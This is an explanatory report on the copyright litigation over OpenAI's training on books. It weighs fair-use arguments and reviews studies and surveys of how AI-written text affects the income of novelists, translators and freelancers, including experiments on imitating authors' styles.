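OpenAI's main precedent is the Google Books case, which the Authors Guild lost in 2015. Google had scanned millions of books to build a search tool that showed users three short extracts at a time. The plaintiffs' experts pieced together as much as 16 percent of a book from these extracts, yet the appeal court found the use fair. OpenAI points out that nobody has recovered nearly as much of a book from its models. Sag concludes from such cases that technical copying is fair if it neither brings an author's expression to a new audience nor significantly harms the market.

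The Guild answers that a search index helps readers find a novel, whereas a language model can write a competing one. It says OpenAI's documents show that the company meant to replace authors, though much of the evidence is blacked out in the public version of the Guild's filing. A brief by entertainment unions, which Kang quotes, includes an early OpenAI employee's prediction that better models would make genre novelists worry "about us substituting for them on Amazon". The remark shows that someone at the company foresaw the competition, but it does not by itself prove that OpenAI used novelists' books in order to compete with them.

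The Guild also replies that OpenAI did not need these particular books. The Guild relies on the 2023 Warhol decision, in which the Supreme Court looked for a reason to copy the specific work, such as a parodist's need to evoke the original. In the Guild's view, a chatbot could recommend parks or write computer code without being trained on *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI replies that a model needs an enormous volume of text, and that using whole books was a reasonable way to get it.

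The Google Books comparison helps the Guild. A search tool that leaves out *A Game of Thrones* cannot find anything in it, so Google had a reason to scan each book. A language model trained without the novel would be almost unchanged. The same is true of any other single book in the collection, but leaving them all out could make the model noticeably worse at writing prose. The strength of the Guild's argument therefore depends largely on whether a company must justify copying each book or only the collection as a whole.

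### Competition from new books

Kang reports that at least 44 of the 56 briefs discuss market dilution. The argument against counting it as a harm has three steps:

1. Copyright lets authors prevent copies and adaptations of their work, but not new books that compete with it.
2. Most AI-generated books copy no particular author's expression.
3. Sales lost to those books are therefore not a harm that copyright law recognises.

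The Authors Alliance calls dilution "ordinary competition" and says the fourth fair-use factor does not cover "new works that compete for the same readers". EFF gives the example of readers who buy AI-assisted romances instead of Julia Quinn's *Bridgerton* novels. If the romances do not infringe her copyright, Quinn cannot keep them off the market, just as she could not stop a human rival.

OpenAI adds that courts have long disregarded some real losses. A savage parody may destroy demand for a song, and a search result may answer a reader's question and cost the author a sale, but copyright protects against neither. OpenAI argues that the scale of AI output makes no difference, because increasing a harm doesn't bring it under copyright law. The Department of Justice agrees and considers dilution a "deeply flawed" theory, according to *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*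 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026).

Another argument rests on the purpose of copyright, which in the US Constitution is to promote progress. EFF's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed in April in music publishers' case against Anthropic, describes AI tools as "powerful engines for human creative expression". On this view, a flood of new books made with AI is partly a sign that more people can write. The industry groups CCIA, AI Progress and NetChoice (2026) say more bluntly that copyright exists to promote "Progress—Not Protectionism".

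The campaigners' best reply is that OpenAI needs a legal excuse for copying the plaintiffs' books, and that nobody is asking Stein to ban AI romances. A human rival who borrowed *Bridgerton* from a library made no copy, so Quinn's inability to stop that rival does not settle whether a company that copied her novels can call the copying fair. The fourth factor is the effect of "the use" on a work's market or value, and the copying contributed to a machine that takes sales. The Guild quotes the judge in the case against Meta, who wrote that "indirect substitution is still substitution".

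The judge in Andrea Bartz's case compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, and the Guild rejects this comparison too. Children grow up to write a few books each, over many years, while a model can produce competing books in minutes at almost no cost. The Guild argues that if authors then stopped writing, readers would lose in the long run. This is a good reason to treat the economic effects differently. It is harder to say whether copyright is the right law for dealing with them, since many well-taught human rivals could also ruin an author without infringing anything.

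Sag raises a problem of causation. Copyright belongs to individual authors and covers particular works, and he calls it a "poor fit" for collective harms. Suppose a model trained on a million novels costs their million authors $1 billion a year in lost sales, or $1,000 each. If every novel contributed equally to the model's skill, copying one novel caused $1,000 of the total loss. But that $1,000 was spread over a million authors, so copying the novel cost its own author only a tenth of a cent.

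A judge would therefore find almost no harm to a novel's market from copying that novel alone, but a loss of $1,000 from copying everybody's novels. The Guild favours the broader approach, because courts consider what would happen if a practice became widespread. That approach is also more realistic, since no company trains a model on one novel. But OpenAI can still object that the loss must come from the author's expression reaching readers in another form.

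OpenAI has the stronger argument from precedent, because courts have usually looked for that kind of substitution. The Guild can respond that the fourth factor is broadly worded and that earlier judges did not have this technology in mind. The parties also disagree about whether the plaintiffs have lost any sales.

Sag would recognise some losses that fall between these two positions. In his post *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, he accepts that using information extracted from a source to make a direct substitute for it could count against fair use. This might help a newspaper whose investigation a chatbot retells, but it would do less for a romance novelist who loses readers to thousands of books that resemble hers only in genre.

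### Writers' own need for fair use

Fair use often lets writers quote, parody and research other people's work without permission. The Authors Alliance argues that judges would also apply to writers any rule made for AI, because "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". It concludes that authors who support the dilution theory could restrict themselves.

A biographer might quote a dead poet's letters in a book that draws readers away from an earlier biography by the poet's daughter, who owns the copyright in the letters. At present the daughter can complain if the quotations substitute for the letters. If competition from the rest of the new book also counted, she would have another argument against a biography she disliked.

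The plaintiffs' allies think judges can prevent this. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which speaks for copyright owners, stresses that fair use depends on the facts of each case. A biographer who quotes a few pages and publishes one book is very different from a company that copies millions of books to build a product that can write more. The Guild also describes the threat to authors as unlimited, nearly free output, which no biographer could match.

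Judges could write that limit into a ruling but could not guarantee that later courts would follow it. A threatening letter from an estate can also make a publisher cut quotations before any judge reads them. The risk is greatest for biographers, critics and scholars, and small for a romance novelist who doesn't quote other writers. Organisations representing different kinds of writers may therefore reasonably disagree. The Authors Alliance's warning is most persuasive against a ruling that takes competition into account without mentioning scale.

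### Licences that only large companies can afford

The Department of Justice argues that "only the largest technology companies might have the capital necessary to pay licensing fees". It says that if Stein required licences, a few companies would control AI, and established media companies would collect most of the fees because they own the most text. Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training* makes an argument like the EFF's and also predicts that licensing would "dramatically expand the market power of major media companies".

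The campaigners have their own competition argument. The Open Markets Institute, a think tank that opposes monopolies, told Stein that OpenAI's unlicensed copying is a competition problem. A developer that takes books for free has lower costs than a rival that pays. Some AI start-ups also sided with the authors and publishers, according to *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026) on PayAuthors, a site that campaigns for authors to be paid.

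Licensing would hurt small companies more if they paid per book than if they paid a share of their revenue. Licensing 100,000 books at $1,000 each would cost $100 million, which OpenAI could afford but most start-ups could not. If every developer instead paid 2 percent of its revenue, a start-up earning $5 million would owe $100,000. A collective licence could work this way, although authors would earn little from developers with few customers.

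A permission rule would protect the market leaders if companies that had already trained on books without paying for them could keep their models, while newcomers had to pay. The Authors Guild's demand for payment for past use would reduce that advantage.

As an example of who benefits from cheap AI, the government suggests that a writer with little money could use it to illustrate an article, which "otherwise might require a photographer or license". The example hurts the government's case because the writer saves a fee that a photographer would have earned, which is the kind of loss that the letters' signatories complain about.

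### The difficulty of finding every rightsholder

OpenAI says a useful model needs between hundreds of billions and tens of trillions of words. Any one work adds almost nothing, so finding its owner and agreeing on a price would cost more than the work is worth to the developer. Sag calls it literally impossible to get permission for text on the scale of the internet. He thinks music-licensing bodies are a poor model because they pay a few million people, while web text has hundreds of millions of authors or more.

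The Guild answers that a licensing market already exists. It counts more than 120 publicly disclosed licences between AI companies and content providers, and says payments for books, including compensation for past use, total well over $1 billion. The Copyright Clearance Center, which sells photocopying licences, now offers AI licences too. *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Albanese, 2026) quotes a brief in which the Association of American Publishers and its partners call licensing "practical, beneficial, and commercially reasonable".

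These arguments are partly about different kinds of text. If finding an owner and processing a payment costs $5, a developer willing to pay $50 for a novel can still make a deal, but one willing to pay a hundredth of a cent for a forum post cannot. Books usually have a named author and a publisher, so licensing them is much easier than licensing the whole web. Sag's point still matters for the law, because copyright protects the forum post as well as the novel. A rule requiring permission for everything would need a special arrangement for text whose owners nobody can find, such as an exception or a collective licence that covers non-members.

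OpenAI also argues that a lost licensing fee cannot by itself prove harm, because every fair use deprives the copyright owner of a possible fee. This legal objection would apply even if licensing were cheap. *Amicus Brief of IP Law Professors* (2025), filed in the case against Meta, likewise denies that authors are entitled to a market in copying for a transformative purpose. The Department of Justice and Sag describe at least some existing deals as payments for access to content, which a company may want even if training needs no permission.

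In reply, the Guild cites a 1994 case in which the oil company Texaco had photocopied journal articles for its researchers. The appeal court counted the publishers' lost licence fees against fair use, partly because a practical way to pay already existed. But Texaco's researchers read the articles, which is the use the publishers sold them for. A market for AI licences helps the authors much less if Stein first decides that training serves a new purpose.

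### Training abroad

The last argument is that developers can avoid a strict rule by training in another country, so the country with the rule loses the industry without protecting its authors. The Department of Justice says that paid licensing would put American companies at a disadvantage against rivals in countries that do not consistently respect US copyright, and that this would affect national security.

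The campaigners can reply that a government can regulate sales as well as training. It could require any company selling a model to its citizens to have licensed the books, wherever the training took place. This would be difficult to enforce without disclosure of training data, especially for free models that anyone can download. Developers might also avoid the country, which could deprive people there of useful models. But access to a large, rich market gives a company a reason to comply even if it trains its models elsewhere.

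Writers' organisations have also tried to stop governments from competing to offer the weakest rules, as when British and American groups opposed the Australian plans. Companies can more credibly threaten to leave a small country than the United States, where many of the leading ones, their investors and their customers already are. The size of the disadvantage also depends on what licences would cost. The Department of Justice expressly took no position on whether a licensing system would be affordable or workable, so its warning is little help in estimating how many companies would leave.

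## Whether AI-written text reduces human writers' income

The dispute over market dilution is based on the assumption that AI text takes, or at least could take, money from writers. Researchers have tested this with Amazon sales records, job advertisements and surveys. Their results differ between copywriters, translators and novelists because AI affects each group's income differently.

### How income could fall or rise

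Writers lose income most directly when a client uses AI instead of hiring them. If a shop owner who used to pay a freelancer £200 for twenty product descriptions asks ChatGPT for them instead, the freelancer loses the whole fee. Such losses should show up as fewer job advertisements and contracts.

Authors who sell books to the public have no such client to lose, but AI-written books can compete with theirs for sales. If the number of books that sell doubles while readers' total spending rises by half, average revenue per book falls by a quarter.

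A fall in average earnings per book would not prove that any human author earned less. For example, 100 human-written thrillers might earn £1,000 each. If another 100 thrillers, written by AI, then earn £100 each from people who would not otherwise have bought a book, the average drops to £550, but the human authors earn as much as before. Anyone studying whether AI books crowd out human-written ones therefore has to look at the human-written books separately.

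Fees can also drop when publishers ask writers only to correct machine-generated text. A translator who charges £90 per thousand words and translates 2,500 words a day earns £225. Her publisher then supplies a machine translation and offers £45 per thousand words for correcting it. If she can correct 3,750 words a day, she earns about £169, a quarter less. This loss would not appear in a count of contracts, because she still has the contract.

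AI could also raise some writers' incomes. If a novelist uses it for research and paperwork, finishes three books in the time she used to need for two, and earns 20 percent less per book, her income still rises by 20 percent. Freelancers can charge for improving AI drafts, and cheap translation may let some authors sell abroad for the first time. Makridis suggests in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* that reliable proof of human authorship could become economically important if audiences value human-made work.

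### Self-published novels on Amazon

Crowding is most likely in self-published genre fiction, where listing a book costs almost nothing and readers come back for familiar plots. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied self-published genre e-books released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They excluded titles with almost no sales activity and randomly sampled 15,000 of the rest, roughly matching each genre's share of new releases. They chose the books without looking at the contents, so suspicions about AI could not affect the selection.

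The researchers had 14,419 books left after removing titles without usable sales records. One of the five largest publishers gave them daily sales, prices and ranks up to the end of June 2026. The publisher's terms forbid them to release the data, so other researchers cannot easily check the results.

The team obtained the full texts from authors, libraries and Amazon, and ran each chapter through Pangram, the detector that made no mistakes in the Authors Guild's small test. Pangram splits a chapter into passages and labels each one. A book's score is the percentage of its passages that Pangram did not label as human-written. Chakrabarty and colleagues sorted the books into three bands:

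- no AI text: a score of zero;
- light AI text: a score above zero and up to 25 percent;
- substantial AI text: a score above 25 percent.

None of the books carried a statement about AI use. The table gives each band's market share during the books' launch periods, which cover any pre-orders and the first 90 days on sale.

| Band | Titles | Copies sold | Revenue | Best-selling 5% of titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
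| No AI text | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Light AI text | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | about 17% |
| Substantial AI text | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

A book with substantial AI text earned about half as much, on average, as a book with none, based on each band's share of revenue divided by its share of titles. Raising the cutoff from 25 to 50 percent makes little difference. Books above the higher cutoff were 15 percent of titles and earned 7.1 percent of revenue.

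Most AI-heavy books sold few copies, but some sold very well. The most successful made $643,000 from 80,431 sales in its first year, and eight books under one author name made $1.7 million, both before Amazon's cut. AI-heavy books' share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

Of 824 author names that had released a book with substantial AI text, only 311 published more books per month afterwards. But among the 385 that went on to release more such books, 287 increased their output, and a few published dozens of books a year.

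The top-earning AI-heavy books also shared more unusual wording with earlier books. The researchers looked for phrases of at least five words, such as "my stomach flip-flopping like a fish out of water", that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. Such phrases covered 45 percent of the text in the 50 top-earning AI-heavy books, 38 percent in the 50 top-earning books with no AI text, and 19 percent in novels that had won or been finalists for major literary prizes. This overlap does not prove that a model copied any particular book, and the high figure for top-earning books with no AI text suggests that some of it comes from genre conventions.

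### Comparing books of the same age

Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of sampled books that sold at least one copy in the quarter grew 19.2-fold, but revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell 54 percent. Lower prices did not cause the fall. The number of copies sold grew 7.3-fold, so the average price per copy rose by about 22 percent.

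The ratio is misleading on its own because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. In the first quarter of 2023, every book in the sample was less than three months old, and new books usually sell fastest. By 2026, most were older. The same thing would happen in a market without AI. In the imaginary market below, authors release 100 books every quarter, and each book earns $900 in its first quarter and $100 in every later one.

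| | First quarter of 2023 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Books selling | 100 | 1,300 |
| Revenue from new books | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Revenue from older books | $0 | $120,000 |
| Revenue per selling book | $900 | $162 |

Revenue per book falls by 82 percent, although a new book earns the same as it did at the start. The 54 percent fall in the real data could likewise come partly or entirely from older, slower-selling titles accumulating in the sample.

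To deal with this problem, Chakrabarty and colleagues also compared books at the same age, by averaging launch-period revenue over all the books released each year that had sold at least one copy. This average would stay at $900 in the imaginary market, but in the real one it rose for books released in 2024 and then fell below its 2023 level for those released in 2025.

AI books that sold poorly could still have lowered that average without taking sales from human authors, as in the thriller example. So the researchers repeated the comparison using only books with no AI text. In seven of the eight genres, revenue per book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases. This is their best evidence that human authors earned less from each book.

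The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where revenue per book with no AI text rose 35 percent. AI text reached this genre last and spread least. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a general slump in the market would have affected fantasy too, so AI is a more likely cause of the falls elsewhere. Their argument is reasonable, but it relies on one genre, which may have been gaining readers for other reasons. It also fits poorly with the rise in 2024, when AI books were already arriving in large numbers. Something other than AI must have been affecting revenue that year, and it may have contributed to the later fall.

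Human-written books also held fewer of the top places in genres and months with more AI text. The researchers ranked the sampled books within each genre and looked at the top 25. Books with no AI text held about 88 percent of these places where AI text was least common and about 63 percent where it was most common. But the number of places is fixed, so an AI bestseller pushes a human-written book out of the top 25 even if the AI book attracts entirely new readers.

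Kindle Unlimited may make the competition worse. Books with no AI text had a larger share of sales than AI-heavy books everywhere, but their lead was 8.5 percentage points smaller in the genres that relied most on the service. Kindle Unlimited's shared pool of money could explain the smaller lead, but the sales data do not separate subscription reading from ordinary purchases, and the genres differ in other ways.

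Chakrabarty and colleagues followed books rather than individual authors, so a larger share of beginners among the human authors in 2025 would have lowered the average even if no established author lost anything. The study also covers a single platform, and almost none of its books came from traditional publishers.

In tests, the AI detector Pangram wrongly flagged 0.04 percent of human texts. If that rate applied to each passage of a 300-passage novel, about 11 percent of entirely human novels would have at least one flagged passage and end up in the band for light AI text. This would have little effect on the main comparison, because the books left in the no-AI band would still be human-written.

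Missed AI text is a more serious problem, because any low-earning AI books in the no-AI band would lower its average and make human authors appear to have lost money. Pangram missed only 0.14 percent of AI texts in the same tests, but according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how the text was produced.

### The number and quality of new books

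The economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion for human authors in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*. They studied English-language e-books in all 30 of Amazon's categories, including nonfiction. Releases rose from about 100,000 a month before mid-2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. Between the busiest month of 2022 and the busiest month of 2025, releases grew ninefold in travel and threefold in romance, but only 30 percent in general literature and fiction.

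Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through Pangram, an AI-text detector. They found AI text in almost none of the books from before 2023, but in about 30 percent of releases in 2023, 45 percent in 2024 and more than 60 percent at the peak in 2025. Chakrabarty and colleagues found a lower share, partly because they excluded titles that rarely sold.

The researchers had no sales figures for these books, so they counted customer ratings, which follow sales closely in other data, and adjusted for how long each book had been on sale. They use "quality" to mean whatever makes people buy a book, not literary merit. Books with AI text received 61 percent fewer ratings than human-written books from the same category and month. Ratings for human-written books stayed roughly constant, which seems to conflict with the fall in revenue that Chakrabarty and colleagues found.

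Both findings could be correct, because the two teams studied different books and measured different things. Ratings do not measure what readers paid. The teams also calculated averages differently. Suppose ten novels earn $100 each and an eleventh earns $10,000. If the bestseller's revenue halves, average revenue per book, the kind of average Chakrabarty and colleagues used, falls by 45 percent. Reimers and Waldfogel averaged logarithms, which give a bestseller much less weight, so their measure would fall by only about 6 percent. Human-written bestsellers may therefore have lost revenue while the typical human-written book did about as well as before.

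Reimers and Waldfogel also found that authors who had published before 2023 released more books from 2024 onwards. In the latest version of their paper, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, they add that these authors' output of books without AI text held steady. So AI has not driven established authors out of publishing on Amazon. But these findings are about the number of books released, not authors' earnings. An author might even write faster because each book brings in less.

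The economists estimated that the AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond what they pay, by 0.4 percent in 2023, 3.3 percent in 2024 and 7.2 percent in 2025. The 2025 estimate ranges from 3.2 to 9.8 percent, depending on how closely one book can replace another for readers. The low end assumes closer replacement, which means that readers gain less from the extra books and existing authors lose more sales to them.

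AI books may become stronger competitors. Less experienced and less successful authors were more likely to use AI, which explained most of the ratings gap between books with and without AI text. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, those with AI text still did worse, but the difference shrank each year from 2023 to 2025. They attribute this to better technology rather than to practice, because authors who had used AI more did not do clearly better with it.

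### Freelance writing and translation

The evidence that AI replaces writers is stronger for freelance work, because researchers can compare writing jobs with jobs that AI cannot easily do. Demirci and colleagues compared online job posts for writing and coding with posts for more manual work, before and after ChatGPT came out. Posts for writing and coding fell 21 percent relative to posts for manual work, according to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025). A general slump would have reduced both, so the extra fall points to AI. Writing posts fell most, by about 30 percent, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*.

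Hui and colleagues found smaller losses on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace. In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, they report 2 percent fewer contracts and 5 percent lower earnings for freelancers in the occupations most exposed to AI. The study covered 92,547 freelancers and only the first few months after ChatGPT's release, according to TheWrap's *Study Finds ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay*. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025) reports that the freelancers with the highest past earnings lost the most.

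Job posts can fall by 30 percent while contracts per remaining writer fall by only 2 percent, if many writers leave. For example, if posts fall by 30 percent and 28 percent of writers leave, each remaining writer has only about 3 percent less work. A study reviewed in *AI and jobs* (2025) found that the number of active freelancers in writing and translation shrank after ChatGPT's release, though demand fell faster. An average for the writers who remain can therefore omit the largest losses, which fall on those who left.

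More recent figures suggest that demand has kept falling. Upwork job posts fell 32 percent for writing and 20 percent for translation in 2025, according to The Financial Express' *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs*. These figures have no comparison group, and posts for IT and networking also fell, by 27 percent, so some of the decline may not be specific to writing.

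*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) links the decline more closely to what people do with ChatGPT. For each kind of work, it compares how often people used ChatGPT in late 2025 with the change in that work's share of Upwork posts since early 2023. Content writing was one of the most prominent uses of ChatGPT, and freelance posts for it fell sharply, probably because businesses now draft their own blog posts, marketing copy and product descriptions. In 20 of the 63 categories, however, either heavy ChatGPT use went with a growing share of posts or light use went with a shrinking one.

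Businesses have also moved money from freelance platforms to AI. According to Mediabistro, a February 2026 study by the corporate-card company Ramp found that more than half of the businesses that paid for freelance platforms in 2022 had stopped by 2025. Spending on these platforms fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent of the companies' total spending, while spending on AI models rose from zero to 2.85 percent. The study covers freelancers of every kind. AI spending rose by more than five times as much as freelance spending fell, so most of the AI money must have come from elsewhere.

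Translators lost work early. In a study covering May 2022 to October 2023, also reviewed in *AI and jobs*, Qiao and colleagues found that freelance translators completed fewer jobs and earned less on average after ChatGPT came out, while web developers completed more and earned more. Teutloff and colleagues later found that demand for writing and translation had fallen most for short jobs, according to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*. A novel takes months to translate, so these results are a weaker guide to literary translation. But Clementine Collett, who ran the Cambridge survey of novelists, said in a talk summarised by the university's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) that publishers are using AI for first drafts instead of hiring translators or ghostwriters.

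There is less evidence about fees for correcting AI text. Some Upwork clients now advertise for people to improve AI output, but the number of posts does not show whether this work pays less per hour than writing did. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) raises the concern that, in the longer term, freelancers who depend on AI may lose the skills that once let them charge more. Makridis thinks creative workers' hours may rise before their pay adjusts.

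### Losses that writers report

Surveys can capture losses that do not appear in marketplace data, but they often mix actual losses with expected ones. The Society of Authors surveyed its members and other authors in January 2024. According to the European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024), 36 percent of translators had already lost work to generative AI, while 65 percent of fiction writers thought it would reduce their future income. downthetubes' *Society of Authors survey reveals a third of translators* adds that 43 percent of translators said their income had fallen because of generative AI.

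The University of Cambridge surveyed 258 novelists, nine in ten of them traditionally published, between February and May 2025. Of all respondents, 39 percent said AI had already reduced their income, and 85 percent expected it to do so in future. The reported losses included income from other work that supports novel writing, such as copywriting and translation. Some also blamed competition from AI-generated books, and others had found books they had not written listed under their names on Amazon.

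In January 2026 five British organisations, including the Society of Authors, published *Brave New World?*, a report calling for stronger regulation of AI. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework* reports that 86 percent of the authors surveyed said AI had already reduced their earnings and 72 percent said it had cut job opportunities. The Freelance's *Tell your MP now about the Brave New World of 'AI'* says the organisations drew on their own member surveys.

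In the United States, *AI and the Writing Profession* (Bernoff, 2025) surveyed writing professionals for Gotham Ghostwriters. Excluding fiction authors, their median income was $91,200, far more than most novelists earn. Publishers Weekly's *New Report Examines Writers' Attitudes Toward AI* (2025) reports that nearly half of the freelancers had seen demand for their work fall because of AI, but 21 percent of the most advanced AI users had seen demand rise. AI may have helped these users win work, or busy writers may have had more reason to learn it.

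| Survey | Loss already suffered | Loss expected |
|---|---|---|
| Society of Authors, January 2024 | Translators: 36% lost work, 43% lost income | Fiction writers: 65% |
| University of Cambridge, early 2025 | Novelists: 39% | Novelists: 85% |
| Bernoff, summer 2025 | Freelancers: nearly half saw lower demand | Freelancers and corporate writers: about three in four |
| *Brave New World?*, January 2026 | Authors: 86% | 57% said their career was no longer sustainable |

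The surveys that found 39 and 86 percent asked different groups of writers, so the rise does not show that losses doubled in a year. *Brave New World?* also reports that 43 percent of literary translators had lower earnings and 36 percent had lost commissions. These figures match the Society of Authors' results from January 2024 and appear to come from the same survey, so they do not show that translators' losses continued into 2026.

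These percentages don't measure how much money writers lost. A novelist who missed one £100 commission counts the same as a translator who lost every client. Writers who have lost work to AI may also be more likely to answer a survey about it, and they often have to guess why a client stopped hiring them. On the other hand, they can't report commissions they never heard about because the client used ChatGPT instead.

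Writers' expectations are even weaker evidence. Liang, Barrington and colleagues (2025) found in *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI* that most authors and illustrators thought AI might displace the work they lived on. Half of the novelists in the Cambridge study expected it to replace their work entirely. These answers help explain why so many writers signed the letters, but they don't show whether the predictions are right.

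### The evidence for each kind of writer

The table runs from the strongest evidence of lost income to the weakest.

| Kind of writer | Evidence of loss so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance copywriters | Strong: several studies of job posts, contracts and earnings, some with comparison groups | Mostly from online marketplaces |
| Commercial translators | Fairly strong: fewer jobs and lower earnings than in a comparison occupation | Best study ends in 2023 |
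| Self-published genre novelists | Moderate: lower revenue per human-written book in seven of eight genres | Other causes possible; no figures for authors' total income |
| Literary translators | Limited: many report lost work and income | No measurement of fees or contracts |
| Traditionally published novelists | Limited: 39 percent report lower income | No comparable study of their sales |
| Ghostwriters | Weak: reports that publishers use AI for first drafts | No figures for fees or contracts |

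Poets are missing because none of these studies measures their income separately.

Traditionally published novelists could lose a good deal of income without losing any book sales. The typical full-time author in the Authors Guild's survey earned half of their $20,000 income from related work such as editing. If AI replaced a third of that work, such an author would lose about $3,300, or a sixth of their income. Sales data for novels would not show this loss, even if researchers carefully separated human-written books from the rest.

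## Whether AI can imitate a particular author, and who may object

The studies of Amazon's shop measure competition from AI-written books in general. Authors with distinctive voices may also face competition from text that reads like their own. Most respondents to the ALCS survey worried about such imitation. How justified this worry is depends largely on whether the imitator prompts a general model or fine-tunes one on the author's books.

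### Prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting a model to imitate an author takes little skill. A user asks ChatGPT for a page in the style of Margaret Atwood, perhaps pasting in a few of her passages as samples. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so the result depends on any samples and on whatever the model learned about Atwood's work in training.

Fiction that AI writes from a prompt tends to sound alike, whichever author it is supposed to imitate. One likely cause is post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) compared how one model continued the same human-written stories before and after post-training, and concluded that post-training narrows the range of themes, emotions and style.

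To imitate an author by fine-tuning, someone first cuts the author's books into passages of a few hundred words and has a model summarise what happens in each. Further training then adjusts the model's weights until it can turn a summary into something close to the author's passage. The imitator can now give the model a summary of a new scene and have it write the scene in the author's style.

### A blind test with 50 authors

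Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, compared both methods with skilled human imitators. With help from five doctoral students in English literature, they chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Atwood, Kazuo Ishiguro, Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Sally Rooney. For each author they prepared 20 sample passages, a description of the style and a summary of one further passage. The task was to write that passage from the summary in the author's style, in up to 450 words.

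The human competitors were 28 writers, nearly all from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. They could choose whom to imitate, had no time limit and earned $75 an excerpt. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 excerpts in total.

In the first condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and samples as the writers. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages used in the test.

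The judges were the 28 writers, who served as experts but never assessed their own work, and 516 college-educated readers recruited online. They compared one human and one AI excerpt at a time without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. Separately, they chose the one closer to the author's style, with the author's original for reference. The table shows how often each group chose the AI excerpt.

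| | Expert judges | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, closer in style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted AI, better written | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned AI, closer in style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned AI, better written | 58% | 70% |

The researchers report the percentages for fine-tuned AI, and those for prompted AI follow from their odds ratios. These ratios can exaggerate the margin if read as wins per loss. When experts judged style after fine-tuning, they chose the AI excerpt about three times for every time they chose the human one (0.74 ÷ 0.26, or 2.85). The reported odds ratio is 8.16 because it divides those odds by the odds of choosing the human excerpt (0.26 ÷ 0.74, or 0.35), which squares the margin.

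Fine-tuning also removed many of the clichés that make AI text recognizable. The detector Pangram flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts as AI-written, but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. The two Amazon studies relied on Pangram, so they would probably have counted most books from a fine-tuned model as human-written.

The fine-tuned model won more often than it lost on style for 29 of the 30 authors and on quality for 28. It did no better for authors with more published words, so a small body of work offers little protection.

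Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The writers in the experiment would have earned about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. But the $81 covers only the raw text. If an editor then spent 200 hours at $40 an hour turning it into a coherent novel, the total would be $8,081, and the saving would fall from 99.7 percent to about two thirds.

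### What the experiment leaves open

A 450-word excerpt can show a voice but not whether a writer can sustain a plot. The assignment also supplied the characters and events, so the competitors did not have to invent the story. The results for fine-tuned AI depend on only 30 AI excerpts, one per author, each compared with three human ones.

The experiment compared the AI's imitations with those of other imitators. The researchers left out the original writing because judges might have recognised it or found it online. Lit Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us* describes students who preferred AI imitations of Junot Díaz and others "to the writers themselves", but the experiment did not test that.

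General readers barely agreed with one another about the quality of the fine-tuned pairs. Their agreement was 0.12, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the experts' was 0.67. The general readers' preference for AI is therefore an average of very different tastes.

Unlike readers in a blind test, readers in a shop see a name on the cover. The University of Michigan Alumni Association's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) reports that people find the same creative writing less authentic and enjoyable when they believe AI helped produce it. A publisher that labelled an imitation as AI-generated might lose much of the advantage found in the blind test, though a low price could win back some readers.

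The judge in the authors' case against Meta thought AI books were unlikely to "meaningfully siphon sales away" from well-known writers whom readers seek out by name. The researchers who ran the experiment say their results contradict him. The results do show that a distinctive style does not prevent imitation. But someone who wants the new Sally Rooney novel wants Rooney to have written it, and a blind test cannot measure how many such readers would accept a substitute.

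### How the writers reacted

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, used the same writers and 50 authors again, this time with 131 general readers and a majority vote on each pair. When the AI was prompted, the experts preferred the human excerpt for quality in 82.7 percent of pairs. After fine-tuning, they preferred the AI excerpt in 62.2 percent. Because so much of the material is the same, these results don't independently confirm the earlier ones. The new evidence is the judges' reasons and interviews with 21 of the writers.

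General readers often praised an excerpt because it flowed well or was easy to follow. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long", although he is known for very long sentences. The experts wrote more about the narrator's point of view, the imagery and how particular sentences worked. General readers may therefore have preferred AI partly because they found its prose easier to read.

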